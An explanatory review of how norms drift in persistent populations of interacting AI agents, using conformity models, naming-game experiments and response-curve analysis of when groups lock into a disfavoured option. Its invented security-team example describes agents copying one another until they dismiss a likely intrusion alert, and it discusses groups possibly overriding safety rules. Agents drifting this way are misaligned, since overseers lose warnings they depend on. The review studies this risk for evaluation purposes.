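# Predicting Norm Drift in Persistent Populations of Interacting AI Agents

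## Norms, agent populations and what single-agent tests measure

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads text, decides what to do next and acts through tools such as a browser, a file system or a ticket queue. Operators increasingly run many agents side by side and let them read one another's output. Like groups of people, these groups can settle on shared ways of behaving, which can shift over days or weeks without anyone retraining the models. Researchers who study these shifts draw on philosophy, the theory of cultural evolution and experiments on human groups, and now also on experiments with populations of language models.

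Suppose a team of twelve agents monitors a company's network, and for each alert an agent either escalates it to a human or dismisses it. In one recurring, ambiguous alert, a backup account has sent a lot of data out of the network shortly after a permissions change, and the paperwork is almost complete. When the model behind the agents sees this alert on its own, it escalates more often than not, which is sensible. In the team, though, each agent also sees a log of how the others handled earlier alerts. After a few early dismissals, later agents dismiss the alert a little more readily and add their own dismissals to the log. By the end of the week the team dismisses nearly all such alerts, but any one of the agents would still escalate more often than not if it were tested alone with its memory wiped.

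That week is invented, but Magistrali and Shani (2026) found a similar effect in laboratory experiments. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, they report that alerts an isolated agent judged almost identically could produce sharply different outcomes in a group. The experiments ran over simulated rounds instead of days, and the agents were instructed to match one another.

### Norms and conventions

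A norm is a shared pattern of behaviour that members of a group follow partly because others follow or expect it. Twelve copies of one AI model will agree on many things simply because they are copies, and that agreement is not a norm. To find out whether a pattern is a norm, one has to change what the other agents do and see whether an agent's own behaviour changes too.

A convention is a norm that solves a coordination problem in which any option works if everyone picks the same one. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gave the analysis that still shapes the discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of driving in the United States, where each driver has a reason to keep right because the others do, though the left would work as well. A convention doesn't require an agreement. In David Hume's older example, two men in a rowing boat fall into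 a common stroke without speaking. Once a convention exists, it sustains itself because anyone who deviates alone is worse off. *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (Mohan and Biro, 2026) accordingly defines conventions as arbitrary and self-sustaining practices.

Many of the rules people care about most, such as rules of fairness or of returning favours, often run against a person's narrow interest. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for informal rules of this kind. She sets four conditions. People must know of a rule for that type of situation, expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation), believe that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation), and prefer to comply on condition that those expectations hold. A convention,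 such as driving on a particular side of the road, doesn't need the normative expectation, because people have no reason to break it when others follow it.

Bicchieri distinguishes conventions from social norms by the kinds of games they apply to. Conventions solve coordination games, in which the players mainly want to match each other. Social norms apply to mixed-motive games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player gains more by cheating. A norm of cooperation turns such a game into something like a coordination game, but only while each player expects enough of the others to comply. Without that expectation, people go back to playing selfishly.

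Most experiments on agent populations test conventions. They offer two or more options, reward agents for matching and record their choices. These records can show that agents respond to what others do, but can hardly show that an agent believes others think it *ought* to do something. The results therefore apply most directly to patterns that matching alone sustains, and less to rules that survive only because members disapprove of breaking them. The security team also differs from these experiments because its two options are not equally good. If the backup account really is an intruder, a team that agrees perfectly on dismissal is wrong.

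Norm drift is a change over time in what a population of agents commonly does or accepts, without a change in the agents' underlying models. A change caused by a vendor's model update therefore does not count. If a team dismisses more alerts in a week only because more of them are harmless, that is not drift either, so a measurement of drift has to compare responses to the same alert over time. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines the related term "agent drift" as a progressive degradation of behaviour over long interactions, also without changes to the model's parameters. Norm drift, by contrast, can be an improvement, as when a team comes to check its members' work more carefully.

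### How an agent with fixed weights changes

A language model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. The weights are the numbers set by training, and in most deployments they stay the same while the model runs. They define a function from input text to probabilities over output text, so the output depends on the input. In a group, much of that input comes from other agents.

A single remembered round can move a model from near indifference to near certainty, in either direction, with no change to its weights. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct play a game that rewards two players for choosing the same letter, Q or M. With an empty memory, the model chose Q 49.2% of the time. When it remembered one round in which it had played Q and its partner had played M, it chose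 Q 4.9% of the time. When it remembered one round in which both had played Q, it chose Q 99.7% of the time.

An agent receives text from the past in several ways. The most immediate is its context, the text that the model reads before each answer, which includes the task so far and any messages from other agents. Context is limited and usually ends with the session, so many systems add a stored memory that software writes to and later reads back. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town built for long runs, in which each agent has three such stores: a timestamped record of events and conversations, a diary in which the agent summarises its own experience, and a list of its relations with every other agent, with labels such as alliance, conflict and level of trust. An agent that once wrote "unreliable" next to a colleague's name will read that judgement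 again days later, perhaps without the events that led to it.

Agents may also share files, logs, a billboard or a code repository. On Emergence World's billboard, agents can read posts that were written while they were elsewhere. Shared records let a behaviour pass between agents that never exchange a message, and they can outlast the agent that wrote them.

All these routes form a loop. In the basic step, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes it, one agent's sampled output becomes evidence for another through in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. The second agent's output then becomes evidence for a third. Clearing one agent's memory breaks the loop for that agent, but only until it next opens the shared log.

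A persistent population is a group of agents that keeps interacting over a long period and retains its past through memories, shared records or surviving members. Any one of these may be enough. A team whose operator replaces every agent each night is still persistent if the new agents read the old log. Five agents that debate one question and then shut down, leaving nothing behind, are not a persistent population, even if they strongly influence one another during the debate. Persistence is a matter of degree, and it is low in most experiments, where agents remember a handful of encounters and a run lasts some tens of rounds. Emergence World has ten agents to a town and runs for 15 days, which is much closer to the security team's situation.

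### What a single-agent evaluation measures

A single-agent evaluation measures one model's behaviour with no other agents present. The tester writes a set of inputs, runs the model on each (often many times, because the output is partly random) and scores the answers. Akkil and colleagues compare such tests to exams, with a discrete task, a clean environment and a score within minutes or hours. The tests are cheap and repeatable, and they let testers compare different models under the same conditions.

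Some notation helps to show what the resulting score covers. Write $p(a,h)$ for the probability that the model dismisses alert $a$ when its input also contains the history $h$, meaning whatever it remembers or reads about earlier decisions. The usual test estimates $p(a,\varnothing)$, the dismissal rate with an empty history. In a running team the rate at time $t$ is an average over the histories that the agents actually hold at that time:

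$$\bar p_t(a)=\sum_h P_t(h)\,p(a,h)$$

where $P_t(h)$ is the share of agents with history $h$. The inference from test to deployment treats $\bar p_t(a)$ as roughly equal to $p(a,\varnothing)$. That is sound if the model's decision hardly depends on the history, or if the effects of different histories happen to cancel out. The test has measured neither. More test runs will pin down $p(a,\varnothing)$ to another decimal place and leave the gap exactly as wide as before.

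A tester can narrow the gap by writing invented histories into the prompt, in which no colleague dismisses, then one does, then two, and so on. This produces a response curve, which gives the probability that an agent chooses an option as a function of how many peers it has seen choose it. The test is much more informative but still evaluates a single agent. It does not give $P_t(h)$, because the histories in a real group result from the group's own earlier choices.

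*Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a manifesto for research on interacting agents, holds that agents which avoid deceptive coalitions when tested alone may form them in communication networks with particular structures. It does not estimate how often this happens. Testing agents in a group is also not enough if the group is the wrong size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) warns that current testing practices may overlook risks that arise only at particular population sizes.

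We therefore need to predict what a group will do, and when, from measurements on individual agents, the number of agents, who meets whom and how much each remembers. A forecaster may correctly predict that a team will end up dismissing an alert but have no idea whether that will take a day or a month, and the difference matters a good deal to whoever has to intervene. Sometimes the best possible prediction of what the group will do is a set of probabilities for the different outcomes.

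### The naming game

Much of the experimental work on this problem uses the simple naming game or a close variant. In the version that Ashery and colleagues ran with language models, a trial goes as follows.

1. The experimenter creates a population, typically of 24 agents, all with empty memories, and a pool of ten letters that serve as possible names.
2. The software picks two agents at random.
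3. Each of the two chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. The software shuffles the list of letters for each agent every time, so that a habit of picking the first item cannot favour any letter.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. Each agent's memory receives both choices, the outcome and the points. Only the last five encounters stay in memory.
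6. The software picks a new random pair, and the process repeats.

The prompt tells an agent to maximise its own points, given how its co-player behaves. It does not mention a population or explain how partners are chosen, and no reward depends on the whole group agreeing. Any group-wide convention is therefore a by-product of agents' attempts to match one partner at a time.

The two-letter figures above show why random pairing matters. If one agent plays Q and its partner plays M, each is very likely to switch to the other's letter, so if the same two met again immediately, they would fail to match again about 95% of the time. Pairing them with new partners breaks this cycle. In the ten-letter game, several letters are about equally popular at first, then one becomes dominant. Three of the four models tested reached a shared convention by round 15, and populations of up to 200 agents also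 reached one.

The game is much older than language models. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) traces it to Luc Steels's 1995 work on how artificial agents could build a shared vocabulary. In 2006, Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues reduced it to a few rules in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Their version has no points, and the agents don't choose simultaneously. One agent speaks and the other listens, and each keeps a list of the words it knows for an object. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener knows the word, both agents delete all their other words for the object. If not, the listener adds the word to its list.

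Parts of the prediction problem can be solved for this bare model. The agents are certain to agree eventually, because from any starting point there is some chance that one agent will speak twice to each of the $N-1$ others and use the same word every time, which leaves everyone with that word alone. Let $p$ be a positive lower bound on that chance from every starting point. The probability that the group still disagrees after $k$ stretches of $2(N-1)$ encounters is then at most $(1-p)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows. In simulations, consensus takes roughly $N^{3/2}$ encounters, so the number per agent grows only with the square root of the population. The shift to consensus is abrupt, and relatively more so in larger groups. The words are interchangeable and early accidents decide which one wins, so even complete knowledge of the agents' rules gives only the odds of each word winning.

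Centola and Baronchelli (2015) then ran an experiment with people in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*. They recruited players over the web in groups of 24 to 96 and paired them to name a picture of a face. Both players typed a name at the same moment, and each gained $0.50 if the names matched or lost $0.25 if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choice and did not know how many others were taking part. In groups of 24 where anyone could be paired with anyone, one name spread to more than 60% of players by round 12 and to all of them between rounds 20 and 22. When players were paired only with the same four neighbours, no name took over within 25 rounds, and the most popular one was used by a third of the group on average.

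Most of the language model versions keep the arrangement in which people agreed fastest, where anyone can meet anyone. Agents in a company may well deal mainly with a few fixed neighbours, so it is less safe to assume that the whole group would agree quickly. Awarding points for matching is a further simplification, since a security monitor isn't rewarded for matching its colleagues and must have some other reason if it copies them. The game also doesn't specify how an agent should weigh what it remembers. An agent whose five memory slots hold three dismissals and two escalations might dismiss three times in five or nearly always, and this difference greatly affects where the group ends up.

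## Conformist transmission: how copying the majority changes a norm

Researchers in cultural evolution study how behaviours spread when individuals learn from one another. They calculate how a given copying rule changes a behaviour's share of the population at each step, and much of their mathematics comes from population genetics. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed conformist transmission, a rule by which an individual adopts the majority behaviour with a probability greater than the majority's share. An agent that follows this rule and remembers three dismissals and two escalations will dismiss the next alert with a probability above 60%.

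The natural comparison is unbiased copying, in which an agent copies one colleague chosen at random. Let $p$ be the share of the security team that escalates the ambiguous alert. An unbiased copier escalates with probability $p$, so the expected share at the next step is still $p$. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) gives the example of a behaviour that 60% of a population performs. Under unbiased copying, 60% of the next generation will perform it too, whereas conformist copying might raise the figure to 65%. The glossary of *Cognitive culture* (Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) equates unbiased copying with "cultural drift", a much narrower idea than norm drift.

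### The equation

Boyd and Richerson's equation for the next share, $p'$, is

$$p' = p + D\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $D$ is the strength of conformity. The formula comes from a simple story about sampling, in which each individual observes three others, as *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* points out. Suppose an agent looks at three randomly chosen colleagues. With probability $D$ it does what most of them did, and otherwise it copies one of them at random. Most of the three will be escalators with probability $p^3+3p^2(1-p)$, which differs from $p$ by exactly $p(1-p)(2p-1)$. At $D=0$ copying is unbiased, and at $D=1$ the agent always follows the majority of its three. A negative $D$ describes a lean towards the minority.

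The factor $p(1-p)$ is the probability that, of two agents picked at random, the first escalates and the second dismisses. It is zero when everyone agrees, because there is nobody different to copy, and largest at an even split. The factor $2p-1$ is the escalators' share minus the dismissers' share. It is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when $p$ is below, so copying always favours the larger camp. The share changes slowly near an even split, because neither camp has much of a lead, and near unanimity, because few agents are left to convert. It changes fastest when the majority stands at about 79%.

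With $D=0.3$ and $p=0.6$, the two factors are 0.24 and 0.2. The share rises by $0.3\times0.24\times0.2=0.0144$, to 0.614, so the next step starts from a larger lead. Escalation reaches 83% after ten steps and passes 90% after thirteen. From a start of 40%, it declines at the same pace.

Other formulas behave similarly. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses one that raises each behaviour's share to a power $f$ before comparing them. With $f=1.1$, a 60% majority attracts about 61% of copiers, and this small excess over proportional copying eventually drives the more common behaviour to 100%.

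*Conformists and Mavericks* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2007) shows that following the majority of a sample exaggerates a behavior's lead in the group more when the sample is larger. If 60% of the team escalates, escalators form the majority in 65% of random samples of three, 68% of samples of five and 79% of samples of fifteen. An agent that follows the majority in a long log may therefore move the group further toward the more common behavior than one that remembers three encounters.

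### When one behaviour is better

So far the two behaviours have been equally good. Suppose now that the backup account really is an intruder, that escalating is better, and that agents can sometimes see this. Each agent compares results with one randomly chosen colleague and may switch to that colleague's behaviour. A dismisser meets an escalator with probability $p(1-p)$, and an escalator meets a dismisser equally often. Let $s$ be the amount by which the dismissers' probability of switching exceeds the escalators'. Escalation then gains $s\,p(1-p)$ per step, and adding this to the effect of conformity gives

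$$p' = p + p(1-p)\,[D(2p-1)+s]$$

The share stops changing when everyone dismisses, when everyone escalates, or when the bracket is zero. Setting $D(2p^*-1)+s=0$ and solving for $p^*$ gives

$$p^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{s}{D}\right)$$

With $D=0.3$ and $s=0.1$, $p^*$ is one third. A team at exactly one third would stay there, but any small change in the share would then grow. At 40% escalation the bracket is $0.3\times(-0.2)+0.1=0.04$, and the share grows to 41%. At 30% the bracket is $-0.02$ and the share shrinks. So escalation, the better behaviour, spreads only from above one third, even though every agent that compares results is more likely to switch towards it than away from it. If $s$ is at least as large as $D$, escalation spreads from any positive starting share.

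A group of this kind is bistable, meaning that it can settle in either of two states depending on its history. Conformity protects both states. If escalation is the norm and 5% of agents dismiss, their share falls to 3.2% at the next step, because conformity and the payoffs both favour escalation. If dismissal is the norm and 5% of agents escalate, their share falls to 4.2%, because conformity outweighs the payoffs, which still favour escalation. As Efferson and colleagues put it, conformity merely exaggerates whatever biases are already at work.

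The one-third threshold assumes that every agent is willing to switch. Agents who never switch change the threshold, and experiments on committed minorities cover that case. The value of $s$ depends on the results agents see, which may be a poor guide to what is good. A missed intrusion may stay hidden for months, whereas the time saved by dismissing an alert is visible at once. If the visible results favour dismissal, so that $s=-0.1$, more than two thirds of agents must escalate at the start for escalation to survive.

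Henrich and Boyd report John Tooby's objection that if conformity is strong enough to preserve differences between groups, it should also stop a newly beneficial behaviour from spreading after the environment changes, so natural selection ought to work against it. They answered with simulations in which individuals differed genetically in how much they relied on copying and in how conformist their copying was. Individuals with clear enough evidence from the environment acted on it, and the rest copied. When the environment had a 20% chance of changing in each generation, conformity still evolved to nearly its maximum strength, and at 40% it reached about 80% of the maximum. Reliance on copying, however, fell from 67% when the chance of change was 2% to 20% when it was 30%. Conformity was beneficial because the copiers were copying a population in which many individuals had checked the environment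 for themselves.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that agents don't compare payoffs and base one decision in ten on their own investigation, which leads them to escalate correctly 80% of the time. If everyone starts out dismissing, the team ends up escalating about 94% of the time when $D=0.3$, but only about 11% when $D=1$. Whether a bad norm persists therefore depends on the balance between conformity and independent judgement, so an estimate of $D$ alone isn't enough to predict it.

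Henrich and Boyd point to coastal New Guinea as a possible human case of such a lock-in. People there did not put feathers on their arrows, although they had probably seen others do so for centuries and feathered arrows are clearly better. A group may also keep an odd practice because it punishes people who depart from it. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* presents a later model which predicts that norm reinforcement, rather than conformity, sustains differences between cultures.

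### Other biases in copying

A copier may respond to something other than how common a behaviour is. *Formalising prestige bias* illustrates content bias with someone who prefers larger tennis rackets, whoever owns them. The equivalent among agents is a leaning that the model acquired in training, which all copies of the model share. Payoff bias is a tendency to copy those who do well, and the term $s$ above is a simple version of it. *Conformity in mate choice* also lists prestige bias, a preference for copying high-status individuals, and similarity bias, a preference for copying those who resemble oneself. An agent that gives extra weight to entries signed "lead analyst" would show prestige bias, even if the lead analyst runs on the same model as every other agent.

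These biases can produce similar group records. If dismissals rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, the agents may be conformists, or they may all lean towards dismissal and have needed time to encounter the idea. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* used simulations to test whether other processes, such as copying within subgroups or reluctance to change, could produce the S-shaped pattern associated with conformity. Its title states its conclusion. To distinguish conformity from these other processes, an experimenter has to control what an individual agent sees and record how it responds.

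### Do people copy majorities more than proportionally?

The best-known conformity experiments, run by Solomon Asch in the 1950s, cannot show whether people copy the majority disproportionately. Participants matched the lengths of lines after a group of confederates had unanimously given a wrong answer, and many went along with the group. Efferson and colleagues point out that larger majorities would also sway an unbiased copier more, and even someone with a mild bias towards the minority. The proportion of participants who gave the wrong answer was always lower than the confederates' share of the group. That does not prove a bias towards the minority either, because participants could see the right answer for themselves.

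Efferson and colleagues tried to remove that conflict. They had 70 students in Zürich choose repeatedly between a red and a blue technology. One paid about 38 points on average and the other about 30, with a lot of random variation. Thirty students worked in groups of five and saw their own payoffs after each choice. The other 40 never saw theirs and learned only how a group of five had just chosen, for instance three red and two blue. The game ran in six blocks of 25 rounds, and the colour that paid more on average could change between blocks.

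Afterwards, 28 of the 40 said they had tended to follow the majority, and their choices gave an estimated $D$ of 0.38. On the fitted curve, such a person chooses the majority colour 75% of the time when the group splits three to two, compared with 60% under proportional copying. The other 12 had an estimated $D$ of −0.48, but the model fitted them badly. The study calls them mavericks because they largely ignored the information. Stronger conformists earned more because the groups they watched were learning which colour was better. The majority was never wrong for long, so the experiment can't show whether the conformists would have stopped following it once that was no longer profitable.

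Conformist copying appeared under narrower conditions in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan, Rendell and colleagues, 2011), which reports four experiments with a total of 255 people. In the most direct test of conformity, 57 participants judged whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles and rated their confidence. They then saw what up to twelve others had apparently chosen, and decided again. The probability of switching followed the S-shaped conformist curve only when participants saw many others' choices and had low confidence in their own. Even then, a bare majority against the participant did not produce disproportionate switching, although the theory predicts that it should. In another experiment, participants saw how one other person ranked on the task and were more likely to copy that person if the rank was high, which is evidence for payoff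 bias.

Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, looked for disproportionate copying of the majority outside the laboratory and did not find it. They invited visitors to Edinburgh Zoo to answer questions on cards, either in writing or by drawing. A board above the desk showed 16 earlier answers, and the experimenters set the proportion of written ones at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, with seven sessions for each. Across the 738 cards analysed, the share of answers that were mainly text was 38% when the board showed no writing and 69% when half the displayed answers were written. A straight line fitted the results nearly as well as a curve, and the curve's slight bend was opposite to the S-shape that conformist transmission predicts.

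The fitted line is what would result if about half the visitors copied a random card and the other half ignored the board and wrote 85% of the time. Claidière and colleagues calculate that if they had started with only drawings and refilled the board after each session from the latest answers, writing would have climbed to roughly 80%. A modest preference combined with proportional copying can therefore give one behaviour a large majority. Unlike in the conformist equation, there is no threshold to cross, and the population moves towards the same mix from any starting point.

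Eriksson and Coultas (2009) argue in *Are people really conformist-biased?* that social psychology gives the conformist hypothesis little support. They note that Latané and Wolf's influential theory of social influence in effect predicts a bias against the majority.

The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Morgan and colleagues found that the effect of social information alone matched the conformist pattern, but people also weighed their own judgement, and the combined effect often did not match it. In Zürich the copiers had no payoff information of their own to weigh, while the zoo visitors could follow their taste for writing or drawing. This would make conformist copying most likely when an individual has little other information, as with an ambiguous alert. The zoo result is hard to square with that explanation, because visitors did not know what would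 win the prize and should have looked to the board for guidance. Claidière and colleagues suggest that exaggerated copying may appear instead when people want approval or fear punishment.

A forecaster can use the response curve without knowing the psychology behind it. If every agent responds to the whole group's current behaviour, that behaviour can stay constant wherever the curve crosses the diagonal line that represents proportional copying. The zoo curve crosses it once. Conformity combined with a modest payoff advantage produces three crossings, and the middle one is the threshold. Researchers have now measured such curves for language models, which are much easier to question repeatedly than people.

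### Which assumptions matter for agents

Unlike all these human experiments, the naming game rewards matching. An agent that wants points and expects a random partner should choose the more common letter even if its lead is small, so the incentive alone favours strongly conformist behaviour. High conformity in the game therefore doesn't show that the same agents would copy as strongly when judging alerts.

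The equation also assumes that everyone observes a random sample of the same population. If agents read only their neighbours' decisions, a behaviour that 30% of the whole team follows may be the majority within one group of neighbours and survive there. A log shared by the whole team prevents this, but it can overrepresent agents that act more often. Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, distinguish the behaviour that most individuals perform from the behaviour that occurs most often. Suppose three fast agents dismiss 20 alerts each while nine slower ones escalate four each. Three quarters of the team escalates, but 62.5% of the log entries are dismissals, so an agent that follows the majority of entries will dismiss.

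The equation also treats all members alike. If they differ only in how conformist they are, using the average $D$ for everyone introduces little error, provided that they all sample at random and choose afresh at each step. It is a more serious problem if different behaviours are best for different members. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* that conformity benefits a learner when the same behaviour is best for the learner and for those it copies, and harms it otherwise. For example, an agent that guards payroll data may do badly by copying agents that guard a test server.

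Similarity among agents can also make the majority less reliable. Morgan and colleagues stress in their four-experiment study that majorities tend to be right provided that individuals decide independently and do better than chance. Twelve copies of one model may misread an alert in the same way. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among twelve different analysts, but an agent that copies the majority is just as likely to follow it in either case.

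Many real choices have more than two options. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* finds that with more than two options, if conformists observe three others, the option that starts out most common still takes over. If they observe more than three, and how strongly they conform depends on the sample, the group may instead settle into a lasting mixture, cycle between options or vary chaotically.

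For behaviours on a continuous scale, such as a risk score from 0 to 100, it is unclear what counts as the "majority". Many models assume that people move towards the average opinion. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) proposes that they favour clusters of similar opinions instead. If nine people answer 100 and one answers 0, the average is 90, an answer nobody gave, but a conformist would probably say 100. The paper tested its model on data from people estimating the correlation in a scatter plot, and it fitted better than averaging under many of the conditions examined. In simulations, it often moved groups towards the ends of the scale faster than averaging did, so a forecast that assumes averaging could badly underestimate how quickly a team's scores become extreme.

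## How language model agents respond to a majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured the response curves of nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as gun control and gun rights, renewable energy and fossil fuels, and cats and dogs. They then ran groups of agents to see which opinions the groups ended up with.

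In the main experiments, a group consists of 50 agents that run on the same model, and each holds one of the two opinions. The software picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents with the opinion each supports, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The answer becomes that agent's opinion, and the software picks again. Agents have no memory, don't see their own previous opinion and get no reward for agreeing. The software also renames every agent at random and shuffles the list at each step, so agents can't track one another. An agent can respond only to the two labels and the number of other agents that support each one.

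Without the naming game's points for matching, any majority-following comes from the model and the wording of the prompt.

### A curve with two parameters

De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of the group by its balance of opinion, $m$. To calculate it, they subtract opinion B's supporters from opinion A's and divide the result by the size of the group. The balance runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. If $p$ is the share that supports A, then $m=2p-1$, the same factor that appears in Boyd and Richerson's equation. The probability that an agent chooses A closely follows

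$$P(m)=\tfrac12\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\}$$

for almost all the models and pairs. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, so $P$ rises from 0 to 1.

The parameter $h$ is the model's own leaning. An agent is indifferent when $m=-h$, so $h=0.1$ means a 55% majority for B cancels out the model's leaning towards A. The parameter $\beta$ is how strongly the majority influences the agent. At $\beta=0$ the agent picks A or B with equal probability, and as $\beta$ grows, smaller majorities are enough to make its choice nearly certain.

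When $\beta$ is above 1, the agent is conformist in Boyd and Richerson's sense, at least near its point of indifference. The curve of $P$ against the share $p$ has a maximum slope of exactly $\beta$, while proportional copying has a slope of 1 everywhere. Boyd and Richerson's rule reaches a slope of only 1.5 even at full conformity, when an individual always follows the majority of three others. A language model with $\beta=2$ therefore reacts more sharply to a small majority than that individual does. Unlike the individual, this model departs from a unanimous group about 2% of the time when it has no leaning.

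The curve stayed S-shaped when De Marzo and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and when they reworded the prompt in five ways. But the values of $\beta$ and $h$ changed with the wording, sometimes enough to change the forecast for a group, so each measured value applies to a particular combination of model, question and prompt.

### When a group can settle on either side

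To get from one agent to the group, suppose that every agent responds to the same balance $m$. This is a mean-field model, a calculation that treats each agent as responding to the population's average behaviour. A share $P(m)$ of the agents will then choose A, so the new balance is $2P(m)-1=\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$. Updating one agent at a time slows the movement but doesn't change where it stops. The group is at rest when

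$$m=\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$$

We assume $h$ is positive, so the model leans towards A. The slope of the right-hand side at a resting point is $\beta(1-m^2)$. The resting point is stable if this slope is below 1, because a small disturbance then shrinks, and unstable if the slope is above 1, because the disturbance grows.

When $\beta$ is 1 or less, the right-hand side is never steeper than the diagonal line it has to meet, so the two meet only once and the group always ends up on the side of its leaning. When $\beta$ is above 1 and $h$ is small, they meet three times. The outer two points are stable, one on each side, and the middle one is the threshold between them. A larger $h$ raises the curve and brings the threshold closer to the stable state on B's side, until the two merge and vanish. At that moment the curve only touches the diagonal, so its slope there is exactly 1:

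$$\beta(1-m^2)=1 \quad\text{and so}\quad m=-\sqrt{1-1/\beta}$$

The equation for a resting point can be rewritten as $h=\tfrac1\beta\,\text{artanh}(m)-m$, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Substituting this value of $m$ gives the largest leaning at which the group can still rest on the disfavoured side:

$$h_c=\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}-\tfrac1\beta\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}$$

The group is bistable if $\beta$ is above 1 and $|h|$ is below $h_c$.

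Suppose the security team's agents have $\beta=2$, for which $h_c$ is about 0.27, and lean towards escalation with $h=0.1$, so that an agent which sees an evenly split log escalates 60% of the time. The threshold is at about 60% dismissals. If 70% of the team dismisses at the start, the share rises to 77% after every agent updates once, to 85% after another round, and eventually to about 96%. If 55% dismisses at the start, the share falls to 50%, then 40%, then 23%. The threshold is higher than the 55% at which a single agent becomes indifferent, because indifferent agents choose each side equally often, which brings the group back to an even split.

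A strong leaning does not always prevent lock-in. The table converts $h_c$ into how often an agent that sees an even split can choose its preferred option while its group can still get stuck on the other one.

| Pull of the majority, $\beta$ | Largest leaning that allows lock-in, $h_c$ | Choice of the preferred option at an even split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
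| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

For example, with $\beta=4$ and $h=0.5$, an agent facing an even split makes the preferred choice 98% of the time, but a group that starts with more than about 87% of its agents making the other choice will stay with that choice.

The calculation leaves out chance, which matters in a group of 50. Near the threshold, a few unlikely answers can decide which state the group ends up in, and a long enough run of them could in principle move a group out of the disfavoured state. De Marzo and colleagues therefore call that state metastable, meaning long-lived but not necessarily permanent.

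The calculation also assumes that each agent sees all the others. If an agent sees only five others chosen at random, its sample will often misrepresent the group, which weakens the group's influence on it. If the agent responds to proportions among five as it would among fifty, a $\beta$ of 2 gives a slope of only about 1.3 at an even split. A curve measured with complete lists would then overstate the risk of lock-in for agents with short memories.

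### Which opinions lock in

Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, leans towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". Groups of Gemma agents that started evenly split always moved towards self-identification. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, different runs ended at opposite extremes. When 90% did, nearly every run stayed with biological sex classification. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups returned to renewable energy from every starting point. Groups of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, likewise always returned to self-identification on the gender question.

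More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the two-state region for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a light version of Gemini 2.5 and 30% for GPT-5 mini. In the remaining pairs, the leaning was too strong or the pull of the majority too weak for a group to stay on the disfavoured side. All nine models ran with extended reasoning off or at a minimum and answered with only the chosen opinion, so the shares could be quite different for agents that think before they answer.

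De Marzo and colleagues then tested the calculated boundary on groups of interacting agents. For each model they drew 20 opinion pairs at random and ran ten simulations per pair, with 95% of the agents starting on the disfavoured side. Groups inside the calculated region mostly stayed on that side, and groups outside it returned to the favoured one. This is good evidence that the fitted curve is accurate, but weaker evidence that the method would work elsewhere, because agents that have no memory and see the whole group can do little except follow their response curve. In a further experiment, they tipped groups using committed minorities, which are agents that never change their opinion.

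The paper calls a group "misaligned" when it settles on the side opposite to the one it would choose from an even start. By that definition, a group stuck on dogs is misaligned if its model slightly prefers cats. Most of the 100 pairs are questions on which reasonable people disagree, and the agents only endorse a label, without acting on it. Developers train models to keep a rule such as "do not delete the audit log" whoever objects, which would presumably show up as a very large $h$, and an agent asked to break such a rule can refuse to take part. In these experiments, the software discarded any answer that named neither opinion and kept the agent's previous opinion, so a refusal had no effect on the count. The paper gives no $\beta$ or $h$ for a safety rule. The table above suggests that a strong leaning would not be enough by itself to keep a group following the rule if the majority's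 pull were also strong, but it is an open question whether models treat safety rules this way at all.

### What makes a model yield

Most other measurements follow Asch's design. The experimenter asks a model a question, then asks again after reporting that several peers gave a different answer, and counts how often the model switches. This tests one end of the response curve, where all or nearly all the peers agree.

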